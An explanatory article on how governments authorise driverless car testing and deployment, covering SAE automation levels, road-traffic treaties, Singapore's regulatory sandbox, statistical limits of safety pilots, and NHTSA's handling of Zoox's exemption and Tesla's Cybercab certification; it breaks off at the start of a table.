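# Driverless car law: how governments authorise testing and deployment, and whether one jurisdiction's approval spreads to others

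## What must the law settle before a car may drive itself?

Driverless car law is the set of rules under which governments let vehicles drive themselves on public roads. Nearly every country has built it on existing rules about how manufacturers must build cars, how drivers must behave, who may run a taxi and who pays for a crash. Almost all of these rules assumed that a person was driving. Removing the driver creates separate problems for each set of rules, and a different authority is usually in charge of each. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving only in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

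### What counts as driverless

Suppose a hotel guest orders a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, to a theatre three miles away. The car arrives with nobody in the front seats, and it steers, brakes and detects cyclists without human help. Its hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the developer designed it. This car's domain might be the city centre in anything short of heavy snow, so the guest could not order a ride to a farm forty miles out. If heavy snow began halfway to the theatre, the system itself would have to bring the car safely to a stop, because nobody on board has the job of taking over.

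The guest's own car may also steer and brake by itself on a motorway. If the guest must keep watching the road and stays responsible, the law treats this as driver assistance rather than self-driving, however similar the two cars look.

Engineers sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5. The standards body SAE International first issued the scale in 2014 and last revised it in 2021, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The right-hand column below follows the plain-language explanations in *Driving Automation Definitions*.

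| Level | SAE's name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives, with help on both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does not drive, but must do so if prompted, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Never has to drive for safety, though the system cannot reach every destination |
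| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Never has to drive, wherever the trip leads |

Robotaxis are Level 4. An automated driving system (ADS) is any system at Level 3 or above. SAE uses the term "Driver Assistance" only for Level 1, but regulators commonly use it for Level 2 as well, and most of the legal trouble arises at Level 2.

SAE assigns the level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The level also depends on the role the design gives the human, not on what the human actually does. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Nor does the level measure how well a system drives, since a clumsy Level 4 system ranks above an excellent Level 2 one. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the ODD together as the developer's promise to the public, which seems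 the right approach for a regulator. When a company declares its car to be Level 4, somebody still has to check whether the car can do what the company has promised.

SAE's scale of driving automation is a recommended practice and not legally binding, but governments have built on it. China's own grading standard broadly parallels SAE's levels (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, Chinese regulators introduced two mandatory standards, divided at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. One covers "combined driver assistance" and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026). The other covers vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems and takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

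### Five questions and the authorities that answer them

Before the hotel guest can take that ride, governments have to answer five questions, and a single office rarely answers them all.

Vehicle regulators decide whether the car's design is acceptable. They usually work at the national level or, in the European Union, under common rules. They can reject a robotaxi without a steering wheel before anyone reviews its software, if the standards require controls that a human can use.

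The legislature that writes the traffic code, which may be a national parliament or, in the United States, a state legislature, decides who counts as the driver. Traffic codes require a driver to give way, obey signals and stop after a collision. If no driver is on board, legislators have to name a substitute, or courts will have to find one. One candidate is the automated system. In *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles*, Australia's National Transport Commission considered at what levels of automation the system should count as being in control. Another candidate is the company. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, pointed out that developers continue to supervise, update and maintain their systems after sale, so in a sense the company drives the car.

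A registration office, road authority or transport ministry then decides whether the vehicle may use the road, and under what conditions. Many governments begin with a test permit or a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes specific rules for a limited time under supervision.

Carrying paying passengers requires a further permission, normally from the body that licenses taxis and ride-hailing. Fleming (2020), in *Technology is Outpacing State Automated Vehicle Policy*, found that every American state had designated an authority for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Where the legislature had not told those authorities what to do about driverless ride-hailing cars, their role was unclear.

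Courts and legislatures decide who pays after a crash, through the law of negligence, product liability and compulsory insurance. In an ordinary collision, the argument usually begins with the drivers. For a robotaxi, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2013) lists manufacturers, designers, data providers, owners, operators and passengers as parties among whom a court might have to divide responsibility. Who is liable depends heavily on who counts as the driver, so some legislators prefer to settle both questions in the same statute.

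Holding one of these permissions does not give a company the others. A company can have an approved vehicle without the right to charge fares. It can also be licensed to charge fares in a city but barred from selling its newest model in the country because the car has no pedals.

### Permission before, or correction after

Vehicle regulators use one of two systems. Under type approval, used in European countries, a manufacturer submits a model to an authority and may sell it only once the authority certifies that it meets the rules. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the standards and starts selling them, while the authority checks afterwards and orders a recall if something is wrong. The division extends to the United Nations, where vehicle rules fall under two separate agreements, of 1958 and 1998, as Connected Automated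 Driving's *Worldwide level* (2026) explains.

The effect of missing standards depends on who certifies the car. An authority that must certify cars before sale may be unable to certify an automated driving system until someone has written requirements to test it against. A manufacturer that certifies its own cars has nothing to declare about automated driving if the standards don't cover it. American federal standards were long in roughly this condition. According to Electronic Design's *Ticketing Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith concluded that they assume a driver without requiring one. In 2020 Fleming called the technology "largely self-regulated", with federal policy confined to voluntary guidance.

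The choice of method also affects whether other countries have an approval to recognise. Type approval produces a certificate, which a foreign authority can accept or reject. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the company declares that its car complies, and unless a problem arises, the government makes no official decision.

Jurisdictions also differ on whether automated driving on public roads is lawful until somebody forbids it or needs permission first. Smith (2014) argued in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* that the United States belongs to the first group. Starting from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, he reviewed the 1949 Geneva road traffic convention, the regulations of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the federal vehicle regulator) and the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and found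 nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving.

Smith's conclusion contradicted newspaper reports of the time, which said driverless cars were illegal in all fifty states until a legislature legalised them. In his view, Nevada, Florida and California, the first three states to legislate, had added requirements rather than legalised anything. Nevada required companies to register both the vehicle and its operator, while neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, did not.

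The word "probably" in Smith's title is warranted, because some existing laws were hard to apply to automated driving. New York required a driver to keep one hand on the wheel, and the District of Columbia demanded "full time and attention", so a person in the driver's seat might have to behave like a driver even when the machine needed no help. It was also unclear how a rule that calls for "reasonable" or "prudent" driving applies to decisions that engineers made months earlier. In remarks in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?*, Smith said that the matter comes down to "a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion", and that a state that welcomes automated driving will probably conclude that its laws already allow it, while a state that resists will conclude the reverse. Legality then depends partly on the attitudes of officials, which is a weak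 basis for a company about to buy a thousand cars. This helps to explain why developers wanted statutes that Smith thought they could often do without.

Driverless cars are not lawful by default everywhere, even within the United States. Fleming found that in 2020 the District of Columbia required every vehicle on its public roads to have a human driver able to override the automation at any time. Under such a rule, a car with no one at the wheel is unlawful until the legislature acts. Arizona's failure to pass a bill left companies freer than Nevada's success did, but in a jurisdiction that requires prior permission, the same failure would have kept driverless cars off the road. Counting statutes is therefore a misleading way to judge which governments are most open to driverless cars.

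### The driver in the treaties

Two treaties that no state legislature could change were a possible obstacle to driverless cars. The Convention on Road Traffic, signed at Geneva in 1949, and its more detailed successor, signed at Vienna in 1968, set common traffic rules so that motorists can drive abroad, and many countries base their national traffic laws on them. Vellinga (2019) observed that both are built around the idea of a driver. Article 8 of the Geneva convention requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". The Vienna wording is almost the same. Article 1 of the Geneva convention, as quoted by Stanford CIS (2012), defines a driver as any "person" who drives a vehicle, guides animals on a road, or is in actual physical control of either.

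Smith thought that in 1949 a deliberate rule that motor vehicles must have drivers would have seemed about as necessary as a rule that they must stay on the ground. The wording is still binding, however, and in the United States a treaty is federal law that no state can override. By 2020, Smith counted 133 countries bound by one or both conventions: 52 by Geneva alone, 34 by Vienna alone and 47 by both. The United States joined Geneva but not Vienna.

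Governments have read the driver requirement in three ways. Some hold that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated vehicles have none and break the rule. Others accept a human who controls the vehicle at a higher level, by choosing the destination or telling it to stop. Still others think the conventions never contemplated automated driving and so do not apply to it. Smith observed that civil law countries that ratified the Vienna convention and copied its provisions into their own codes tend towards the strict reading, while common law countries under the Geneva convention lean towards the looser ones. In 2013 he proposed a still looser reading of the Geneva text. He argued that a vehicle counts as controlled when its driving is no less safe, reasonable or lawful than a person's, whoever or whatever its legal driver may be.

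For governments that read the treaties strictly, only an amendment would help. Geneva can change only if two-thirds of its parties actively accept an amendment, and none has ever succeeded. Vienna can be amended without active acceptance, and its parties had already amended it in 2016 to treat driver assistance systems as compatible with the duty of control, on certain conditions. The new Article 34bis, which the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) prints in full, takes the same approach. It deems the driver requirement satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations for vehicles, any applicable international instrument, and domestic legislation on operation. The consolidated Vienna text that the Dutch government publishes at Overheid.nl (2022) contains the accompanying definition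 of an automated driving system as of 14 July 2022.

The drafters chose the word "deemed" carefully. If they had written that automated vehicles are exempt from needing a driver, they would have implied that such vehicles broke the old rule, and therefore still break the almost identical rule in the Geneva convention, which nobody can amend. The 47 countries under both treaties would have had to argue that a robotaxi has a driver under one but not the other. "Deemed" also lets governments regard the article as either a change or a confirmation, depending on whether they thought automated driving was already lawful.

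So the article mattered most to Vienna countries that took the strict view. It did not directly help countries bound only by the Geneva Convention, such as the United States, which still rely on interpretation. Even a Vienna country that wants the benefit probably has to pass legislation, because the article requires the ADS to comply with domestic legislation on operation. The article's final sentence also limits its effect to the territory of the country whose rules apply, although these conventions ordinarily exist to let a car and driver from one country use the roads of another. A French robotaxi that crossed into Spain, for example, could not rely on Article 34bis and French law there, even though a French family can drive in Spain on French papers.

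Some governments have wanted a new treaty for automated vehicles, partly because the existing treaties differ from one another. The United Nations agenda *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a meeting of the drafters on the subject for December 2025.

### Three things that can cross a border

The text of a rule, the approval of a vehicle and a company's permission to operate spread from one place to another in different ways, and people may mean any of the three when they say that driverless cars were approved somewhere and that other places will follow.

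Legal wording is the easiest part of driverless car law to spread, because any government may copy another's without asking. The SAE levels, for example, began with an engineering society and became an international standard in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). China's grading standard is closely related to them. These shared definitions did not put any foreign cars on Chinese roads. Even with matching statutes, two countries can each require their own tests of every vehicle.

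Vehicle approval applies to a model. Under mutual recognition, a treaty or a union's law requires one authority to accept another's certificate. Under voluntary recognition, an authority chooses to accept it. The UN's 1958 Agreement exists largely to provide mutual recognition. Vehicle approval covers only the first of the five questions, the one about design. An authority that must accept a foreign certificate for the robotaxi's braking, or even for its whole driving system, has not agreed to let the car pick up a guest outside a hotel.

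A company's permission to operate is the most local of the three. It typically names an operator, an area and a set of conditions, and it rests on a judgement about particular streets. Another city can ask the company to apply again. Even within the United States, Fleming recommended common minimum standards in 2020 so that automated vehicles could legally cross state lines. The company can show the next regulator its record of miles driven and crashes reported, which the regulator may weigh heavily or ignore.

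## What do test permits, pilots and regulatory sandboxes allow, and what do they prove?

A company usually starts its record of miles on a closed track, where a mistake can't hurt bystanders. Singapore opened a two-hectare track in November 2017 that copies the country's road layouts and traffic rules, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The company then drives on public roads with a safety driver in the vehicle who can take control, and later without one. It may start carrying passengers, often invited guests who ride free, before or after it removes the safety driver. Paying customers normally come last.

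A regulator's questions change as testing moves towards paid service. While a safety driver is on board, the regulator mainly wants to know who will pay for a crash and whether the driver can stop the car. Once the car runs without a safety driver, a careful regulator asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It also asks who monitors the cars remotely, how many cars each person watches, and what a car does if the connection drops. Paid service also involves taxi and ride-hailing authorities, which are concerned with fares and passenger protection. Companies file incident reports at every stage.

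Companies can get stuck at the testing stage for reasons unrelated to their technology. In the District of Columbia, several operators are testing and intend to start a service once the law allows it, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the district's transport department.

### What a sandbox adds to a permit

A test permit lets a company try something within the existing law. If that law requires a registered vehicle with a licensed driver, the permit alone doesn't exempt the company. A regulatory sandbox adds a power to suspend or rewrite such rules, so that the regulator can learn what the permanent rules should be.

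Singapore has also tried a narrower method. In 2014 it issued an exemption for a single trial of no more than two specified vehicles, according to a summary by Legal Wires, a legal publisher. The government has to write a new order like this for each project. In February 2017 it asked Parliament for a broader power. Introducing the amendment in *Opening Speech by Second Minister for Transport Ng Chee Meng*, Ng (2017) explained that the Road Traffic Act, like most traffic laws, assumed a human driver. The new power would cover vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and leave out driver assistance such as cruise control. It would last five years, after which the ministry would either consider permanent legislation or return to Parliament for more time.

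Section 6D of Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic Act 1961* (1961) lets the transport minister exempt companies, participants and vehicles from provisions of the act and of four other statutes, which cover bus services, compulsory motor insurance, taxis and ride-hailing, and the Public Transport Council. One minister can therefore deal with most of the questions that other countries divide among separate authorities, using a single set of rules. The transport minister must consult the minister responsible for law and order before the rules affect a provision that belongs to another ministry.

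The minister has used much less of this power than the act allows. The *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2017) exempt unregistered vehicles in an approved trial mainly from registration and related taxes. In return, the operator pays a fee of S$27 per vehicle and a road tax of S$30 a day or S$1,600 a year. The Rules do not relieve anyone of the duty to drive safely.

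Under the Rules, nobody may run a trial with the automated system switched on, or use a vehicle with such a system on a road, without authorisation from the Land Transport Authority (LTA). An applicant describes the vehicles, the system and the purpose, and the authority may ask for documents stating that the vehicle and system are safe for the intended use. These documents can amount to less than a safety case, because a statement that something is safe need not include the argument for it.

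The authority then attaches conditions, which it uses to take a company through the stages. It may confine the vehicles to an area, require a safety driver in the seat or an operator monitoring the car, ban passengers, and ban fares. A company that wants to drop a condition must satisfy the authority that the change will not affect safe operation, and the authority may order a demonstration or tests first. Removing a safety driver therefore requires a change to one company's conditions in Singapore, while in some places it requires a new law.

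Every operator in the sandbox must hold liability insurance or, if it has tried and failed to buy any, deposit at least S$1.5 million with the authority. Each vehicle needs a recorder that logs its position and speed at least twice a second. The recorder must also log whether a person or the machine is driving and each time an operator overrides the system. The operator must keep the data for three years and report malfunctions and accidents by the authority's deadline.

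The fines are small, at most S$5,000 for a repeated unauthorised trial, and losing the permission matters far more to a company with cars on the road. The authority may cancel or suspend the permission for a breach, or because it thinks the trial no longer serves the public interest. A cancellation takes effect even while the operator appeals to the minister. Under the act, an operator that breaks a condition of an exemption also loses the exemption for as long as the breach continues, and prosecutors can charge it with the offence from which it was exempt.

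### Singapore's sandbox in 2026

The sandbox's first five years ended in August 2022, but Parliament had already agreed to five more to facilitate more trials, according to LTA's *Factsheet* (2021). Under the current act, the sandbox ends on 24 August 2027. A bill introduced in September 2026 would move that date to 31 December 2028, so that existing services can continue "until a more holistic legislation is implemented", according to the Ministry of Transport's *First Reading of Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026). Parliament debated the bill on 7 October. The permanent law is due to be introduced in 2027, Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026) reported the same day. If both plans hold, the sandbox will have lasted more than eleven years instead of the five originally intended.

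The bill would also open a second sandbox, for footpaths and cycling paths, until 30 September 2031. Singapore law treats an automated road sweeper on a public path as a motor vehicle and bans it, so each operator now needs an individual exemption. The Parliament of Singapore's *Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) would instead let the minister approve trials, special uses and whole "testbeds", which only the public body in charge of the land could operate. The minister could also set conditions under which a type of vehicle may use the paths outside any approved trial. That power looks more like ordinary regulation for a limited period than an experiment.

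On the roads, most of the activity is in Punggol, a residential town in the north-east. In a 2019 presentation on Singapore's plans, Chin listed it among three new towns that would get driverless buses and shuttles in the early 2020s. Shuttles began carrying passengers there in April 2026. On 22 June, after a trial for invited guests, the transport company ComfortDelGro opened free rides to anyone with its booking app (Xinhua). Its service uses technology from the Chinese firm Pony.ai. The ride-hailing company Grab announced an on-demand service that would open to the public in the last quarter of 2026 at commercial fares, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). By October, close to 10,000 people had ridden the Punggol shuttles, and members of parliament still described the services as trials, according to *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore*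 (2026) from NTUC, the national trade union federation.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) had planned to put six driverless buses on two public routes from the middle of 2026. On 12 October it said that it had dropped the plan and was looking at smaller trials, according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026). The change suggests that the LTA has kept at least some control over the pace of its pilots.

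### How many miles make a proof

A pilot can show that a service works on particular streets, that people will use it, and that the emergency services know what to do when a car stops in the wrong place, but it can rarely show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, according to *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. If the human death rate is *r* per mile, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a chance of about e^(−*rn*) of covering *n* miles without a death. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%, which happens when *rn* is about 3, so the fleet must drive about 3/*r* miles without a death. The 275 million figure uses the American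 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Grab plans to expand its fleet in Singapore from 10 vehicles to 50, according to CNA's *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50* (2026). If each of 50 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, a high figure for a town service, the fleet would cover 2.5 million miles a year and take 110 years to reach 275 million. Even driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, it would take about 25 years.

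Fifty cars with ordinary human drivers, covering the same 2.5 million miles, would have about a 97% chance of getting through the year without a death. A pilot that ends without a death therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the system drives better than a person. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so testing can measure their rates sooner. The table applies the same formula to the 2013 American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, and adds the 50-car pilot.

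| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 110 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 19 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 8 months |

The last two rows are too optimistic, because they assume that a fleet can drive millions of miles without anybody running into it. Suppose instead that the cars really are involved in half as many injuries per mile as human drivers. A test would then need roughly 16 million miles, over which human drivers would have produced 12 injuries and the fleet about 6. Even then the fleet would have only about a 60% chance of passing. Our 50 cars would take more than six years to drive that far, which is longer than the sandbox that Singapore first planned. A larger fleet would cover the distance quickly.

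Waymo, the American robotaxi company, is the best example of a company that has driven enough to test its safety statistically. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers its driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. It compares the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal vehicle regulator with police-reported crashes involving human drivers, matched for vehicle type, kind of road and location. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes chosen because the mileage allowed a statistical test: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (margin of uncertainty 87% to 99%).

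This is strong evidence about injuries. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports are public and others can check the calculations. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, while a robotaxi's cameras record every scrape, so the human figure for minor crashes is less reliable. Deaths are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles, since the national rate would predict only about 0.6 deaths. Waymo's own count had reached 127 million miles by September 2025, and a company growing at that pace can expect to drive enough miles in ordinary service to compare death rates, which a town pilot can't.

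Waymo's record also provides little evidence about other companies' systems. Buckley and colleagues describe safety performance as uneven across operators. Companies also update their software constantly, so the miles a company drove last year are evidence about last year's version. Waymo's figures are useful to a regulator in Singapore because they show that driverless cars can be safer than people on certain American streets, but the regulator still has to find out how safe the shuttles in Punggol are.

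### Disengagement reports

Because crashes are rare, people have looked for a more frequent event to measure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test there to report disengagements, which occur when a test vehicle leaves automated mode because the technology has failed or because the safety driver has to take over to keep the vehicle safe. The companies also report miles driven, so anyone can calculate a disengagement rate, and journalists have regularly published rankings based on it.

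The table misleads because the companies test under different conditions. One that tests on wide, quiet suburban roads will report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests mostly in central San Francisco, though the second may have the better system. The rate also depends on how cautious the safety drivers are, so a company can improve its ranking by telling them to wait a little longer before they intervene, which regulators should not want to reward. The reports are useful within a company, where results from the same drivers on the same roads can show whether a new version needs less human intervention.

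Buckley and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still listed disengagement reporting among California's data requirements. But their research mostly reflects material published up to March 2025, and in April 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of particular system failures. Their listing is therefore weak evidence that disengagement reports are still required.

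Singapore's recorders capture similar information, including every override, but the operator gives it to the authority on request. The act also requires the minister, when making the rules, to take reasonable steps to keep commercially sensitive material from the public if a company asks. This avoids misleading rankings of companies, but people who live near a pilot may learn much less from it than the regulator does.

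### Learning first, and who bears the risk

The argument for pilots is that they let legislators see the technology before writing permanent rules for it. The studies that Buckley and colleagues reviewed advise cities to use pilots and expand step by step, so that they understand the effects before they scale up. Singapore's ministry likewise says its new sandbox will let companies gain experience and the government refine its rules. A regulator may not be able to measure the death rate of a 50-car fleet, but it can learn how often the cars block a junction, how remote staff handle a breakdown, and whether the reporting rules capture what matters.

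To learn anything from a pilot, a government has to decide in advance what to measure. In the October debate Yeo Wan Ling, a member of parliament and union leader, asked the authorities to start tracking taxi and private-hire drivers' trips, waiting times and earnings before the robotaxi fleets grow much larger. Without those earlier figures, nobody will be able to tell how robotaxis affected drivers' incomes. Yeo also asked for a published roadmap with the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. That request seems to me more important, because without a stated test for success a government can always find a reason to continue a pilot.

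The public's objection is that passengers accept the risk when they book a ride, but other road users, such as children crossing the road, have not consented to it. In November 2026 CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported that one of the vehicles had nearly hit a schoolgirl as she crossed. Parents of young children were especially worried, yet residents were open to the trials continuing. Under the new path sandbox, the minister may make operators publish the area, the dates and the names of those taking part. This lets people complain or take another route, but it does not require their consent. Anyone who hinders a trial without reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$5,000.

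But human drivers also impose risks on children who never agreed to them, and society accepts this because it has settled law on how people must drive and who pays for crashes. A pilot exposes the public to a new risk before that law exists. I think the comparison with human drivers justifies small pilots with good insurance and quick suspension, but it becomes a weaker justification as the fleet grows and the supposed experiment becomes an ordinary transport service.

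Singapore is close to that point. Once companies have bought cars, hired staff and started charging fares, letting a sandbox lapse would shut down a service that people use, and the ministry says the latest extension is meant to avoid that disruption. Each renewal makes the next one harder to refuse. Still, the expiry date has brought the government back to Parliament, which it would not have had to do under an open-ended power, and the unions used the latest occasion to put their demands on record.

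Others find the caution excessive. In *Speech by Louis Chua on Accelerating Autonomous Vehicle Rollout*, Chua, of the opposition Workers' Party, complained that Singapore was "still in the trial phase 12 years on" while bus operators struggled to hire drivers. Chua wanted numerical targets and pointed to Dubai's aim of making a quarter of its transport autonomous by 2030. But a target for the number of vehicles would address a different question from Yeo's, and could push a regulator to expand before it had learned what the pilot was meant to show.

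Singapore has renewed its scheme and promised a permanent law, but has not yet passed one. South Korea has instead widened its scheme: in August 2026 its National Assembly let local governments designate pilot zones for automated driving, Financial News (2026) reported. Neither country has let its scheme expire, but two countries are too few to tell how often pilots end in permanent law.

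## What does the US federal government control, and what can it waive?

The federal government regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers, register cars, write traffic codes and, often together with cities, decide who may carry passengers. No American official has powers as broad as those Singapore gave its transport minister. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These cover matters such as brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection, but include no test of how well an ADS drives.

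The Safety Act, the statute behind these standards, generally forbids manufacturers to sell vehicles that break any applicable standard or put them into interstate commerce, as the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) explains. Because manufacturers certify compliance themselves, a company doesn't need NHTSA's permission to fit an ADS to an ordinary car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals, then run it with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo built its service this way, using Jaguars that still have their controls.

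Federal safety standards become an obstacle when a designer removes a car's manual controls. Standard 135, on brakes, requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", according to NHTSA's questions to Tesla, quoted in Rivers (2026), *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. No federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed to the trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal for *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. A manufacturer may therefore leave out the accelerator pedal but not the brake pedal.

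### How Zoox got its exemption

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, builds a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In 2022 it certified that the car met the existing standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the stalemate lasted about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the car in good faith but acknowledged NHTSA's view that the standards require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

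NHTSA can waive its standards for a demonstration or for commercial use. Zoox obtained a demonstration exemption in August 2025, under a programme that NHTSA had previously limited to imported vehicles, and gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. To charge fares, it needed a commercial exemption, usually called Part 555 after the regulation that governs it.

For a Part 555 exemption, NHTSA must find that the waiver serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act. The applicant must also fit one of four grounds:

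- complying would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship;
- the waiver would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature;
- the waiver would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering safety;
- complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

Nuro, which makes a small delivery vehicle that carries no people, used the low-emission ground in 2020, according to NHTSA's decision. Zoox used the last ground, which compares the overall safety of vehicles, so a missing mirror matters only if the car as a whole is less safe.

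The comparison does not cover how well the software drives. According to NHTSA's Zoox ruling, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), no performance requirements exist for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and the agency had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA could ask whether the car stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but the legal test did not cover whether the software brakes for a child in the road.

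Zoox applied on 22 August 2025. It had to identify each part of the design that prevented certification and explain why the car was as safe as a certified one. It then answered further questions from the agency. NHTSA published the application in March 2026, with the confidential parts removed, and received 120 comments during and after the 30-day comment period. TTD, the transport unions' federation, asked it to reject the application entirely, arguing that Zoox had not given enough verifiable information about risks such as hacking. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that there was "no data behind the promises" (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

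NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, eleven months after Zoox applied. The waiver covers parts of eight standards and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, the statutory cap for this kind of exemption. It had 105 vehicles when it received the exemption. NHTSA also issued an interim rule that lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles built before the grant, so that a company need not scrap its test fleet.

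The cap is low for a carmaker, and Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 robotaxis a year. But 5,000 cars are far more than a pilot needs. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 250 million miles in a year, close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed.

### The conditions

NHTSA can attach any terms it considers appropriate to an exemption, and it used this power to regulate driving, which the legal test had not covered. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* summarises the terms for Zoox, which must have trained remote assistants available at all times. The cars may not run in adverse weather or carry a child under eight alone. Every month the company must report events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations, and it must also disclose major software and hardware releases.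 It must be able to order every vehicle to stop if NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk.

Zoox must keep all its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where its cars run, and sell none of the cars to the public, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). These terms can change because NHTSA sets the permitted operations in separate documents called operational authorizations, which it can widen as the technology matures, or narrow, suspend or revoke.

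NHTSA has closer control over Zoox's 105 cars than over Waymo's much larger fleet, because Zoox needed a waiver and Waymo didn't. Even with the waiver, Zoox still needed state and local permission to charge passengers, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was working with regulators in Nevada and California to get it.

### Tesla certifies instead

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla did not ask for an exemption, and told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting every applicable standard. The agency opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The main issue is how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to a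 car that nobody drives.

Tesla has a strong commercial reason to take this route, since there is no cap on the number of self-certified cars and Elon Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the million. Its legal argument looks weaker. NHTSA rejected a similar reading from Zoox, and the words "foot control" are hard to reconcile with a car that has none. Still, a standard written for human drivers loses its purpose when there is no driver, and NHTSA's plan to change the rule shows that it agrees with Tesla about the policy.

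On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. In one, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls during certification. Rivers notes that if it had, removing them afterwards might break the rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Its public reply was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA can read the answers, but rivals and the public can't judge whether Tesla has found a lawful way to avoid the exemption process.

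### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA has been changing the standards in stages. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a 2022 rule amended 13 crash-protection standards and defined "manually operated driving controls", and the newer proposals use that definition to exempt vehicles without such controls. The table draws on Sidley's article, the list in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* and, for lighting, EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026).

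| Standard | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
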